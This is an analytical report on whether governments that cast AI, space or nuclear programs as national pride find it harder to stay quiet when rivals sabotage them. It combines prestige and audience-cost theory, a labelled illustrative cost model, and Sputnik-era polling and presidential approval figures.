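# National Pride in Strategic Technology Programs and Public Reactions to Setbacks

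## The claim and its terms

A strategic technology program is a technical effort that a state backs because it expects the effort to bring security or power. Examples include space programs, nuclear programs and, more recently, projects to build frontier artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the most capable systems of the day. Governments often present such programs to their citizens as proof of what the nation can do. If a government has told its citizens that an AI project is a matter of national pride, is it harder for that government to say nothing when a rival damages the project?

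Officials already boast about national AI programs, and analysts already discuss attacking rival ones. President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that American official documents would call AI "super intelligence" because, as The Straits Times' *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' as leaders jostle over dangers* reported, he thought the word "artificial" undersold it. RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes him claiming a lead over China "by a lot" and promising to keep it. A month earlier, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, had urged the United States to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks. Other strategists propose that states deter each other by threatening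 to sabotage AI projects. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's expectation that cyberattacks of this sort "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". That depends on whether the attacked country's leaders can let the matter drop, which may be harder if they have boasted about the project.

### Prestige and national pride

Prestige is the standing a state has because people widely believe that others admire it for some quality or achievement. This definition closely follows *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige* (O'Neill 2006), which proposed that a party holds prestige when members of a group generally believe that it has some desirable quality, and this gives it perceived power in the group. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* illustrates the idea with rockets. A country has quality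 if its rockets work, a reputation if other governments think they work, and prestige if each of those governments thinks that the others think so.

Because prestige depends on guesses about other people's opinions, it attaches most easily to achievements with a clear public threshold, such as supersonic flight or a moon landing. Literacy and good government improve by degrees, so nobody can be sure that everyone else has noticed. AI doesn't fit this account well. CNAS warns that AGI's arrival may be neither discrete nor observable, in which case no single event would settle who had reached it. Rankings can substitute for a threshold, and enthusiasts look for them. RedState likened data centers to the dreadnought battleships of the early twentieth century and counted 376 for China against somewhere between 4,767 and 5,427 for the United States. The range of 660 in the US count suggests that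 data center totals are a much less clear marker of achievement than a moon landing.

States will compete for such standing even where the military return is small. Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, notes that the Cold War contests in nuclear weapons and space came to involve national prestige well beyond what the technologies added to hard power, and compares the Chinese-American rivalry in AI to those contests. *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* calls such a contest a "prestige race" to distinguish it from an arms race driven by fear for security.

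National pride is what citizens feel about their country's achievements, regardless of what foreigners think. Survey researchers have measured it for decades. *National Pride in Comparative Perspective* (Smith and Kim, 2005) uses two scales in some thirty countries. One measures how proud people are of ten things, including their country's scientific and technological achievements. The other measures agreement with stronger statements, such as that people should support their country even if it is in the wrong. The two scales correlate only moderately (0.34 in 2003–04), so someone who is proud of the nation's engineers need not think the nation superior to others.

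The Boer War, which Britain fought in South Africa from 1899 to 1902, shows how a country's pride can differ from its prestige. In *The Illusion of International Prestige*, Mercer (2017) uses the war to argue that policymakers judge their country's prestige by their own pride or shame rather than by studying what other governments think, and that they discount the prestige of other countries. If he is right, a government can be proud after a war and wrongly assume that the world admires it. The same could happen with a national AI model that tops a ranking ignored abroad. Pride matters more than prestige to what a government can safely leave unanswered at home, since foreigners do not vote in its elections or work in its ministries.

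### Four kinds of setback

A setback to a program can be a rival's success, the program's own failure, an open attack, or covert sabotage, meaning deliberate damage by a foreign state that does not openly claim responsibility for it.

| Setback | Who is to blame | Whom the government can punish | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's success | Nobody did any damage; critics accuse their own government of falling behind | No foreign offender | Nearly everything, since the rival advertises it |
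| The program's own failure | The agency, its contractors, the politicians who oversaw them | Managers and firms at home | The failure itself; the cause only after an inquiry |
| An open attack | A foreign state | That state, if the government dares | The attack and the attacker |
| Covert sabotage | A foreign state, if investigators can trace it | That state, openly or in secret | Often nothing, or something that looks like an accident |

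Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, is the standard example of a setback caused by a rival's success. TIME's *DEFENSE*, written shortly afterwards, described a country that "takes deep pride in its technical skills" and had come second. Americans directed their anger at their own government. Members of Congress condemned the administration for skimping on defense, although the same Congress had cut about $2 billion from the defense budget. President Dwight Eisenhower said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions by "one iota", but TIME expected the storm over the missile program to be the worst he had yet faced. Critics could blame him for falling behind, but not for letting an attacker go unpunished, because there was no attacker. Nor was there an attacker when the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* were lost in 1986 and 2003, and the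 people at fault worked for NASA and its contractors.

An open attack immediately identifies a foreign culprit. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck data centers of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported the company's account that drones had directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) described outages in banking and payments, and Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that Iran confirmed it had aimed at Amazon. The data centers were commercial buildings, not a government's flagship project, so the episode provides little evidence about national pride. It does show that a government may not control the news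 when a private company runs the machines and has to answer to customers.

Sabotage is harder to classify because it can look like an accident. When a computer worm breaks a centrifuge, the engineer may first suspect a bad bearing. If a foreign service secretly corrupted the training of an AI model, the only visible results might be a disappointing model and a dispute among the staff about who was at fault. Exposure here means that the public learns both that a setback was sabotage and who was behind it. It moves the event towards a different row of the table, because citizens who had blamed their own side's incompetence now see a foreign attack. This may happen years after the damage, and the government then has to account for what it did in the meantime.

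### Not telling and not retaliating

A quiet response is a government's choice not to publicize an attack, not to retaliate visibly, or both. An open response involves public blame, visible retaliation, or both. A government that publicly names the attacker but does not visibly retaliate fits both definitions, so it is unclear from the word "quiet" alone whether it refers to publicity or retaliation.

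During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions against American pilots, and American intelligence detected them. According to Lawfare's review of Austin Carson's *Secret Wars*, the American government did not reveal this until it declassified the documents about half a century later. Carson uses the term collusion for cases in which one government detects another's covert intervention and neither publicizes nor confirms it. He attributes this to fear of escalation. Leaders worry about "constraints created by domestic hawks" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2019), and secrecy keeps the provocation from people who would demand a response. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* adds that states sometimes decline to acknowledge an intervention that is already common knowledge, so even an open secret can serve this purpose.

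Silence does not rule out retaliation. In an interview with E-International Relations, Carson points to his work with Keren Yarhi-Milo on whether covert retaliation can show resolve to an adversary. He also concedes that collusion has a drawback, because an intervener who is confident that nobody will expose it runs less risk and may be more willing to intervene.

Leaders who tell the public about a setback and then respond with restraint can be judged for that restraint immediately. Those who conceal it face that judgment only if the setback is exposed, but then they may have to answer for the concealment as well. If presenting a project as a source of pride makes restraint politically riskier at home, it may also give leaders a stronger reason to conceal setbacks. The visible result would then be more secrecy, with no increase in retaliation.

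### The claim as five links

The claim that pride makes a quiet response more costly consists of five steps, each of which could fail:

1. Official framing of the program as a national achievement raises citizens' pride in it.
2. The public learns of the setback.
3. The public blames a foreign state.
4. Hurt pride becomes a demand for retaliation.
5. Leaders who hold back pay a domestic cost, in approval, votes, elite support or freedom of action.

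If each step held four times in five, independently of the others, the whole sequence would hold about one time in three. The claim is also comparative. It requires that leaders suffer more for holding back when they have made the program a national cause than when they haven't. Citizens might be furious about foreign sabotage of any large facility, even one no president had praised, and in that case pride would have added nothing. The claim involves no threat, unlike the audience costs that theorists of crisis bargaining study, where leaders suffer for making a public threat and failing to honor it.

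Framing may not raise pride. In *What Makes People Proud of Their Country?*, Silver, Clancy and colleagues (2026) asked 33,486 people in 25 countries to answer that question in their own words. In Hungary, 11% named their country's record of innovation, far more than in most other countries. Israel, with its high-tech industry, reached 9%. Open questions produce low percentages, and people who don't mention technology may still say they are proud of it when a survey lists it as an option. For AI in particular, *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, cites a Gallup finding that 71% of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area. People can oppose a local data center and still want their country to lead in AI, so this doesn't refute a link between framing and pride. It does make it unsafe to infer public feeling from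 what a president says instead of from polls about AI itself.

This report concerns the public of the country under attack. The best evidence on whether that public finds out, and whom it then blames, comes from past sabotage and from surveys in countries that have been attacked, especially those taken in Iran after the strikes on its nuclear program. In the scenario that CNAS wants Washington to rehearse, the public is Chinese, and the Chinese government has considerable control over what it hears.

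The step from hurt pride to a demand for retaliation looks the weakest in theory, because hurt pride can lead to other responses. Barnhart (2013) found that states that have recently suffered a public humiliation are more willing to spend resources on prestige, which can mean a bigger program and no reprisal. According to the Institute for Advanced Study essay, coercion against North Korea and Iran raises the prestige value of defying it, so continuing their programs becomes a response in itself. The kind of pride also matters. Smith and Kim found that a sense of national superiority was associated with opposition to international cooperation, whereas pride in particular achievements was only weakly related to such views, if at all. Their questions covered trade, treaties and immigration, not the use of force. An attack may not hurt pride at all. Smith and Kim also report that Americans'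 pride in national achievements rose sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That resembles a rally effect, a short-term rise in support for leaders during an international crisis, which may let a leader hold back for a while.

Polls taken after Sputnik or a shuttle accident can test only part of the claim. They can show whether a public that took pride in a program became discouraged when it fell behind or failed, whether people turned on their leaders, and whether they wanted to spend more or give up. They cannot show whether people would have demanded retaliation, or punished a president for refusing it, because there was nobody to retaliate against. Survey experiments come closer to testing this. Researchers describe an invented crisis to randomly chosen groups, vary one detail, such as whether the leader backs down, and compare the groups' approval of the leader. This isolates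 the effect of restraint on approval, but the respondents are judging a crisis that isn't happening to them.

The record of how governments responded to real sabotage has the opposite strengths, but it is hard to interpret. Following Mercer's argument, leaders who mistake their own wounded pride for a loss of national standing may retaliate even when the public is indifferent, so a reprisal does not prove that anyone at home demanded it. Restraint is also hard to interpret, since a government may have held back because it expected no political damage at home or because it had made sure that nobody there would find out.

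## What theory predicts about pride and restraint

Two bodies of theory bear on whether a government can leave an attack on a celebrated program unanswered. Theories of prestige explain why states pay for displays of ability that bring little military or economic return. Theories of crisis bargaining explain what leaders lose at home when they hold back in public. Neither deals with the sabotage of a prestige project, so any prediction has to combine them. Together, they suggest that national pride can make silence both more attractive and more dangerous.

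### Why governments pay for prestige

Prestige, as O'Neill defines it, is useful when a state wants support from others who prefer to join whichever side most others are joining. For example, the leaders of a newly independent country choosing between American and Soviet patronage in 1960 might not care about satellites themselves. But if they think satellites have impressed their neighbors, and the neighbors will lean towards Moscow, they have a reason to lean the same way. O'Neill argues that nuclear tests are good at conferring prestige partly because everybody notices them and partly because they symbolize power.

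Sabotage should do limited damage to prestige as long as nobody announces it. Suppose several governments have each learned from their own spies that a rival's reactor has been wrecked, but none knows that the others know. Each can still assume that the others are impressed by the rival. A public announcement would end that assumption, so a government that values its prestige has a reason not to announce that it was sabotaged. That reason is weaker if prestige depends on a small circle of states. Roren, writing in *International Security*, argues that states seldom gain recognition from the international system as a whole and instead get it from "social clubs" with their own standards. The few states that compete in frontier AI watch each other closely and may already have shared what they know.

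O'Neill also argues that a state can sometimes demonstrate an ability better by refraining from using it. If that holds for retaliation, a state that everyone believes could hit back may lose little standing by choosing not to.

In *The Price of Prestige*, Gilady emphasizes cost, comparing some government spending to the purchase of Veblen goods, luxuries that people want more as the price rises, even when cheaper substitutes are available. Her examples include showy space programs, weapons that a country neither needs nor can maintain, and foreign aid that does little for the recipients. If the expense is what impresses, a government can repair its standing by rebuilding a wrecked program at even greater expense, without having to punish anyone. The Independent Institute's review of her book applies the argument to the Space Force, the military branch that Trump announced in 2018 and said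 would be "great for the psyche of our country". He was appealing to national pride more than to prestige.

Apollo, the American program that landed astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, is the best-documented case of a government spending money to gain prestige. In *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean*, Musgrave and Nexon ask why leaders invest in projects that they expect to bring no appreciable military or economic benefit. They use the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic capital, the possessions and performances that confer standing in a particular field of competition. What counts as symbolic capital changes over time. Colonies, for example, conferred great standing among the powers of the nineteenth century but later stopped doing so. Musgrave and Nexon argue that a dominant state will spend heavily on whatever currently confers standing when others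 doubt its leadership, and will stop when the doubt passes.

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space. That October the United States Information Agency, which handled American publicity abroad, reported on polls in Western Europe. In Britain 78% thought the Soviets led in space and 7% thought the Americans did. In France the figures were 80% and 2%. The agency sent the report only to the White House and two other parts of the government because of its "obvious political combustibility". Officials preferred not to publicize evidence of lost prestige, even when they had no attack to hide.

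By then Kennedy had chosen a crewed Moon landing as his response. He had asked his advisers about a laboratory in space, a flight around the Moon and a robotic landing, but NASA had told him that only a crewed landing gave a sure chance of beating the Soviets. James Webb, who ran NASA, and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had recommended missions "aimed mainly at national prestige". In a recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told Webb that he was "not that interested in space" and dismissed a $125 million particle accelerator at Stanford because "nobody knows anything about it!" Musgrave and Nexon put the cost of the crewed space effort at $98 billion in 2008 dollars, against about $22 billion for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

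They also test rival explanations, including military need. Apollo needed rockets far more powerful than any plausible weapon, and American missiles were moving to solid fuel while NASA used liquid fuel. Foreign publics did see military implications in Gagarin's flight, but Kennedy's advisers kept the Moon project separate from security needs. *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* likewise argues that political scientists have often mistaken the Space Race for an ordinary security contest.

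The evidence about Kennedy's motives is strong because much of it comes from private conversations, but the evidence for a general rule is weaker. Musgrave and Nexon's other case is the fleets that Ming China sent across the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433. They argue that the emperor, who had seized the throne, needed to show that foreign rulers acknowledged him. In both cases the ruler launched the project. Eisenhower, however, faced the same rival in the same field as Kennedy after Sputnik and reacted mildly, so a challenge to a state's prestige does not determine how its leader responds. Kennedy and his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, believed that this mildness had hurt Eisenhower at home and abroad. They therefore built a larger program partly because they feared that restraint would be damaging.

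Nixon also ended Apollo quickly, in 1972, after the Americans had won the race to the Moon and relations with Moscow had changed. If a prestige project's value depends on the contest around it, sabotage should hurt most while the race still looks open, and the same damage a decade later might cause little political trouble.

### Pride without prestige

Mercer doubts that governments gain prestige by spending money on it. If he is right about how policymakers judge prestige, each country ends up admiring itself. He concludes that states "should not chase what they cannot catch".

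Beaumont (2025), in *Rational Illusions*, reexamines Mercer's own case, the Boer War. He accepts that victory won Britain little recognition abroad but disputes that the government was deluded. He finds from parliamentary debates and *The Times* that ministers at first promised no glory. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, called the Boers a "wretched little population", and the government presented the war as a way to avoid humiliation by an inferior. After the Boers won several battles, supporters of the war began to describe them as a "vast military machine" and to stress that British troops were fighting 6,000 miles from their base. By the time Britain had won the conventional war, the government could present the victory as a feat worthy of a great power, and it won a landslide in the election of October 1900.

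An election held just after battlefield victories is weak evidence that the new description won the votes. But the description came before the celebrations, and Beaumont infers that it made the pride possible. The new description also had limits. When Britain confined Boer women and children in concentration camps, the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, tried to present the scale of the camps as a mark of a civilized nation. Opposition members applied the same standard and called the camps barbarous.

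If Beaumont is right, leaders can profit at home from a standing that foreigners do not recognize, and they can lose by it too.

### Public threats and undisclosed attacks

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give up. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues. A leader who does not intend to fight would be unwise to let this cost grow, so the adversary can infer, without a war, that a leader who keeps escalating in public is probably prepared to fight.

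Fearon's model also implies that, once a crisis has begun, the observable military balance has no direct effect on which side backs down. The leader who would suffer more at home for retreating is less likely to do so. Fearon expected that leader to be the one with the stronger domestic audience, typically the leader of a democracy, and concluded that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

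Fearon's argument involves something close to national pride. He writes that a leader who makes a threat "engages the national honor" (quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*), although later survey experiments have cast doubt on how heavily publics punish a leader who then backs down. But a government whose project is sabotaged has usually made no threat, and boasting about an AI project doesn't commit a president to punish whoever damages it. If the president has publicly promised to answer any attack on the country's data centers, staying silent after an exposed attack breaks that promise, and Fearon's argument applies. Without such a promise, any penalty for restraint has to come from citizens' shame or anger that a rival damaged something their government had told them to admire.

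In Fearon's model, a domestic audience can help leaders by making their threats believable. Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* examines leaders who want to avoid an audience because it can make a conflict hard to stop. When a government keeps quiet about a rival's covert intervention, as the Americans did about Soviet pilots in Korea, it avoids pressure from its own hawks, and the rival can withdraw without appearing to run away. Without a public confrontation, neither government accumulates what Fearon calls audience costs.

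Fearon and Carson make similar assumptions about domestic politics. If publics do not punish leaders for backing down, public threats reveal less than Fearon supposed, and the leaders Carson describes have less reason to hide what they know.

Silence also requires the attacker's cooperation. *A Preference for War* (Trager 2024) presents evidence that bellicose rhetoric from a foreign leader makes compromise look like an imposition, which shifts the home leader's political incentives towards war. A saboteur who gloats makes it much harder for the victim to stay quiet, while one who never claims the attack leaves that option open, probably on purpose. Even then, sabotage is harder to keep quiet about than the secret air combat in Korea, which took place in a third country. The victim of sabotage has broken machines at home and engineers who want to know why they broke.

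### Two opposite effects of pride

Suppose a government has spent years presenting an AI project as proof of the nation's talent, and a foreign intelligence service then corrupts a major training run. If the government hides the sabotage and it later comes out, citizens learn that a rival damaged something they admired and that their leaders did nothing visible in response. That inaction looks more shameful to citizens who admired the project more.

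If the government announces the attack instead, it has to admit that foreign agents got inside the nation's showpiece. That is humiliating in a way that sabotage of an ordinary warehouse would not be, because people don't see a warehouse as a measure of national ability. This embarrassment also grows with pride. The claim that pride pushes governments towards retaliation takes account of the shame of being caught doing nothing but leaves out the humiliation of admitting the attack.

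### An illustrative model

The model below is an illustration made for this text. Its numbers are invented and measure every loss in the same arbitrary units. It compares two extremes, a quiet response with neither publicity nor visible retaliation and an open response with both.

Cost of a quiet response = p(h + bP)

Cost of an open response = E + cP

- p is the chance of exposure.
- h is the ordinary penalty for inaction, which leaders would pay after an attack on any important facility.
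- P is the amount of pride that citizens have invested in the program.
- b is the weight of that pride in the penalty for inaction.
- E is the expected cost of escalation.
- c is the humiliation of admitting the attack, per unit of pride.

Leaders who stay quiet are penalized only if the public finds out, so their expected penalty is the full penalty multiplied by p, the probability of discovery. Leaders who respond openly are certain to be humiliated, because they make the announcement themselves.

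One more unit of pride adds pb to the cost of staying quiet and c to the cost of responding openly. More pride therefore favors the open response only if pb is greater than c, that is, if p is greater than c/b. The ordinary penalty h and the escalation cost E help determine which response has the lower cost, but they do not affect this threshold.

Let h = 5, E = 6, b = 10 and c = 4. The threshold is then 4/10, or 0.4.

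| Chance of exposure (p) | Pride (P) | Quiet response costs | Open response costs | Cheaper response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 10 | Quiet, by 7 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 7 | 18 | Quiet, by 11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 13.5 | 10 | Open, by 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 31.5 | 18 | Open, by 13.5 |

When exposure is unlikely, tripling pride raises the domestic political damage of staying quiet from 3 to 7. But it raises the damage of responding openly by 8, twice as much, so the government has a stronger reason to say nothing. An analyst who relied on a poll measuring only how angry people would be about an exposed cover-up would see the penalty rise and could wrongly predict retaliation where the government would choose silence.

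Between these cases, pride favours openness, but not by enough to make the open response the better choice. At p = 0.5, which is above the threshold, the quiet response has a loss of 7.5 and the open response a loss of 10 when P is 1. When P is 3, the losses are 17.5 and 18. The open response has the lower loss only once P exceeds 3.5.

The results depend on two features of the invented numbers. First, h is smaller than E. With no pride, the government loses at most 5 by staying quiet and 6 by responding openly, so it would stay quiet even if exposure were certain. If h were larger than E, a government sure of exposure would respond openly to an attack on any important facility, however little pride people took in it. Second, c is less than half of b. If admitting the attack hurt as much per unit of pride as exposed inaction, the threshold would be 1, and more pride would never favor the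 open response.

### Limits of the model

The model treats the chance of exposure, p, as fixed, but the way a government presents a program may change it. Journalists follow a celebrated project closely, and the public notices when it misses an advertised deadline. If raising P from 1 to 3 also raised p from 0.2 to 0.6, the expected loss from the quiet response would rise from 3 to 21, and the open response, at 18, would become the better choice. But a government with more to lose might guard the project more tightly. If that cut p from 0.9 to 0.3 while P rose from 1 to 3, the expected loss from the quiet response would fall from 13.5 to 10.5.

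The timing of exposure also matters, so the relevant p is the probability that the public finds out while the people responsible still have something to lose. By the time the American government disclosed what it knew about the Soviet pilots, no leader from the period was still in office to take the blame.

Leaders can also change b and c by redescribing what happened, as British ministers redescribed the Boers. Beaumont cites Powers and Renshon's view that bad news about a country's standing tends to lower approval of its president, but that leaders can reframe it. A government might say that rivals sabotage only what they fear, which would make its admission closer to a boast. If that cut c from 4 to 1, the threshold would fall to 0.1. Or it might present restraint as the conduct of a confident power. If that cut b from 10 to 5, with c still at 4, the threshold would rise to 0.8. Neither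 story would be believable after every attack, and Chamberlain's defense of the camps shows that opponents can use a government's own standard against it.

A government may also acknowledge an attack without retaliating, as Iran has sometimes done. In the model, it avoids E but suffers the humiliation and the full penalty for inaction, because everyone knows about the attack. With P = 1 that comes to 4 + 15 = 19, more than either of the other responses at any chance of exposure. This total is probably too high, because the penalty for an exposed quiet response combines anger at inaction with anger at the cover-up, and a government that admits the attack promptly avoids the second. If half of the penalty is for the cover-up, the total for acknowledgment without retaliation falls to 11.5, which is less than for staying quiet at p = 0.9 (13.5) but more than for the open response (10). A rally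 effect could reduce it further, as could a visible effort to rebuild the program. In *Prestige, Humiliation and International Politics*, Barnhart found that this kind of spending on prestige is more likely after a public humiliation.

Finally, the model covers only one attack, so it leaves out the risk that silence encourages another, which Carson concedes. Secret retaliation might discourage a second attack, but only if the attacker understood who had hit back and why. If the attacked government expects more attacks, it has a reason to respond openly now that does not depend on pride.

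## Polls after a rival's success: Sputnik and DeepSeek

Pollsters questioned Americans after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 and after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model in January 2025.

Polls from the time of Sputnik suggest that newspapers and politicians became alarmed first, while most of the public stayed fairly confident, and that a more specific fear of Soviet missiles was common by early 1958. Popular accounts often describe a national panic instead. A writer for HistoryNet, for example, describes Americans as so despairing that they would believe "any scare story".

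### A public that had barely heard of satellites

*American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), from the International Affairs Seminars of Washington, has the fullest collection of early Sputnik polls. It records a meeting held a year after the launch, where Donald Michael, a social psychologist who had advised the National Science Foundation on public attitudes, went through the figures.

The Survey Research Center found that six months before Sputnik's launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. In Baltimore, Sidney Hollander Associates found that 60% had heard of satellites, but only about 17% had a realistic idea of what they were, and about the same share understood what keeps one in orbit. The launch and the mass of popular science writing that followed hardly changed the Baltimore figures.

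A national survey of attitudes to science interviewed one sample six months before Sputnik's launch and a second, of 1,547 adults, six months after it. The researchers reported that 54% had known nothing of earth satellites before the launch, and that fewer than 10% were still unaware of them within a month of it. But hardly anyone without some college education or school science courses could see the launches in a scientific context. Most people had a favorable and rather simple picture of science, and the researchers thought satellite news would do little to change it.

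The United States already had a satellite program before Sputnik. According to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* (2017), American scientists had announced it in July 1955, with the White House's approval, as a contribution to the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month international study of the planet. But the administration had not made the satellite a national cause, and half the country had evidently missed the news. Sputnik couldn't hurt those people's pride in a program they had never heard of, but it did challenge a much broader belief that Americans led the world in technology.

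That belief held up well. Gallup found that only about half of respondents were surprised by Sputnik, although many of them had known nothing about it before the launch. When the Baltimore interviewers asked how the Russians had managed it, 54% had no idea, 25% said the Russians try harder, and 10% said they are better at that kind of thing. In Gallup's poll, 30% credited harder work, 20% German scientists and 15% better organization, while a quarter had no explanation. Most of these explanations do little harm to American pride, because someone who thinks the Russians won by working harder or by using captured Germans can still believe that Americans are the better engineers.

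People could also accept that the country had lost prestige without losing confidence in it. In a Gallup sample from Washington and Chicago, 50% called Sputnik a blow to American prestige, yet 60% expected the next great advance to come from the United States. The *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* found that 65% of Minnesotans thought their country could put up a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet one, though it took 119 days. In an Opinion Research Corporation poll, 13% said that the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% that it was behind but would catch up, and 46% that it was at least level. About half therefore thought that the Soviets were ahead, but fewer than a third of those considered the gap dangerous.

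Three of these polls used local samples, the seminar's notes don't give exact dates or wording, and all the results come secondhand from one speaker who was arguing a case. Raymond Bauer, the other consultant at the seminar, warned how much wording could matter. Polls in 1945 had found a majority for keeping tariffs as they were, but also 75% support for extending a law that let the government lower them. Still, four polling organizations working in different places found much the same calm, and so did an Associated Press reporter in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, who met mostly grins and jokes. The political analyst Samuel Lubell disagreed slightly, because he thought people in New Jersey were hiding some misgivings behind their unconcern and wanted the country to catch up.

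### Who was alarmed, and about what

Michael divided Americans into policymakers in Washington, the "issue-makers" of the mass media, and everybody else, and he thought the first two groups had badly overestimated the alarm of the third. If there was any trauma, he said, it happened in Washington. He thought the public's reaction was closer to that of the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, which put a short article on its third page the morning after the launch, than to that of the *New York Times*, which ran an unusual three-row headline.

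Even among opinion-makers, the alarm took several days to build as commentators worked out what the satellite meant for national security, according to NASA's history of its origins. Domestic news that weekend was mainly about Little Rock, Arkansas, where Eisenhower had sent troops to enforce the integration of a high school. Some people went outside to look for Sputnik, while others stayed in to watch the first episode of *Leave It to Beaver*.

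The press linked Sputnik to missiles within two days. Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* traces the argument through newspapers and the trade magazine *Aviation Week*. A rocket that could lift a satellite could also carry a warhead across an ocean, and as far as the public knew, the United States had no such missile. Senator Richard Russell declared that the Soviets now had "the ultimate weapon". Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this fear by telling an American reporter that the United States would be destroyed in a rocket war. But the coverage was more mixed than its reputation suggests. Near-hysterical articles appeared beside ones that praised the Soviet achievement, and some readers wrote in to defend Eisenhower or say the crisis was overblown.

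Eisenhower acknowledged that the thrust needed to put Sputnik into orbit was some evidence of what Soviet missiles could do, but Russell was far more certain than the evidence justified. The Soviets had tested an intercontinental missile but were nowhere near having enough of them to destroy the United States and survive.

The U.S. Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite*, dated 17 October 1957, less than two weeks after the launch, looks like the best contemporary evidence of panic, but it was an informal analysis by an agency that studied opinion abroad. NASA's summary of it lists a severe blow to American prestige, worry among allies about the military balance, greater credibility for Soviet propaganda, and "near-hysteria" in the United States. Foreigners presumably learned how Americans felt from American newspapers and politicians, who were indeed alarmed. The Globalist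 cites a *Pravda* dispatch from New York that described certain senators as "showing signs of hysteria". The agency's phrase should therefore not be compared with the polls as if both described the same people.

The agency concluded that American agitation was making friendly countries more worried. Politicians who raised the alarm to restore their country's standing were lowering it in the short run. This matters for any government deciding whether to announce a setback.

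Later polls showed more alarm. Gallup found that half of Americans thought the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. By early 1958, according to American Heritage, more than a third believed that the Soviets could wipe out most American cities within a few hours, and one in three expected a world war by the early 1960s. Without answers to the same questions from before October 1957, it is unclear how much of this Sputnik caused. By early 1958 the public had also heard about a second, much heavier Soviet satellite and about the Gaither Report, a leaked study by defense experts that warned of critical vulnerability to Soviet missiles by the end of 1959.

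The polls show a good deal of fear of attack and rather little national shame. That fear could make a public demand protection even if nobody had boasted about the program that fell behind. If the same is true after sabotage, the public's reaction would depend largely on whether the attack seemed to leave people exposed to something worse, and official boasting might add little.

The damage abroad was mostly to prestige, and it lasted longer. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* on the events of 1957 judged that Soviet scientific achievements and well-publicized American satellite failures had led other countries to examine American leadership and guarantees more closely. In July 1959 the U.S. Information Agency's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* called the change in the Soviet image revolutionary. American launches had since restored much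 of the confidence in American science, and most foreigners now regarded the space race as about even, but they no longer assumed that the Soviet Union was far behind. Western Europeans often attributed the Soviet lead in space to Washington's refusal to mount a crash program.

Americans' pride in their technology thus survived an event that permanently changed how foreigners ranked the two countries. Mercer's argument that governments judge their prestige by their own feelings implies that they will tend to misread how others react. Eisenhower did this to some extent, as he was calm about the satellite and slow to see that other people, at home and abroad, were not.

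### What Eisenhower's calm cost him

Eisenhower's administration tried to play down Sputnik. On 8 October his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote in a memorandum to the White House that the satellite's importance "should not be exaggerated", and this became the official line. At a hostile press conference the next day, Eisenhower said that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air" and that he had never considered the matter a race. Sherman Adams, a senior aide, said that the United States had no interest in "an outer-space basketball game". Eisenhower refused a senator's request to call Congress into special session. At first he also declined to give a televised speech, fearing that it would look alarmist.

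Eisenhower had good reasons for his calm response to Sputnik, but he couldn't make most of them public, and critics saw him as an elderly golfer who didn't understand what had happened. Since 1956 he had been looking at photographs from U-2 spy planes, which convinced him that the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles. Publishing them would have meant admitting that American aircraft were violating Soviet airspace. The Soviets already knew about the flights, as American Heritage points out, so the secrecy mainly kept the American public from knowing. He was also pleased that Sputnik had crossed many borders without a diplomatic protest, because this set a precedent for the reconnaissance satellites he wanted to launch. An official told him that the Russians had unintentionally "done us a good turn".

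A government that responds to sabotage with restraint could be in the same position. Its best argument for restraint may depend on secrets, such as its knowledge of the attacker's weakness or its own plans to retaliate covertly. It would then have to ask the public to trust it just after the setback has given people a reason not to.

If the public had turned against Eisenhower for his mild response to Sputnik, his approval rating should have fallen after 9 October. The figures below come from Gallup's *Presidential Approval Ratings*.

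| Poll dates | Approve | Events since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 14–19 December 1956 | 79% | |
| 19–24 September 1957 | 59% | Crisis over school integration in Little Rock |
| 10–15 October 1957 | 57% | Sputnik (4 October); "one small ball" press conference (9 October) |
| 7–12 November 1957 | 58% | Sputnik II (3 November); Eisenhower's address on science and security (7 November) |
| 2–7 January 1958 | 60% | Explosion of the American Vanguard rocket (6 December) |
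| 14–19 February 1958 | 54% | First American satellite (31 January) |
| 27 March–1 April 1958 | 48% | Deepening recession |

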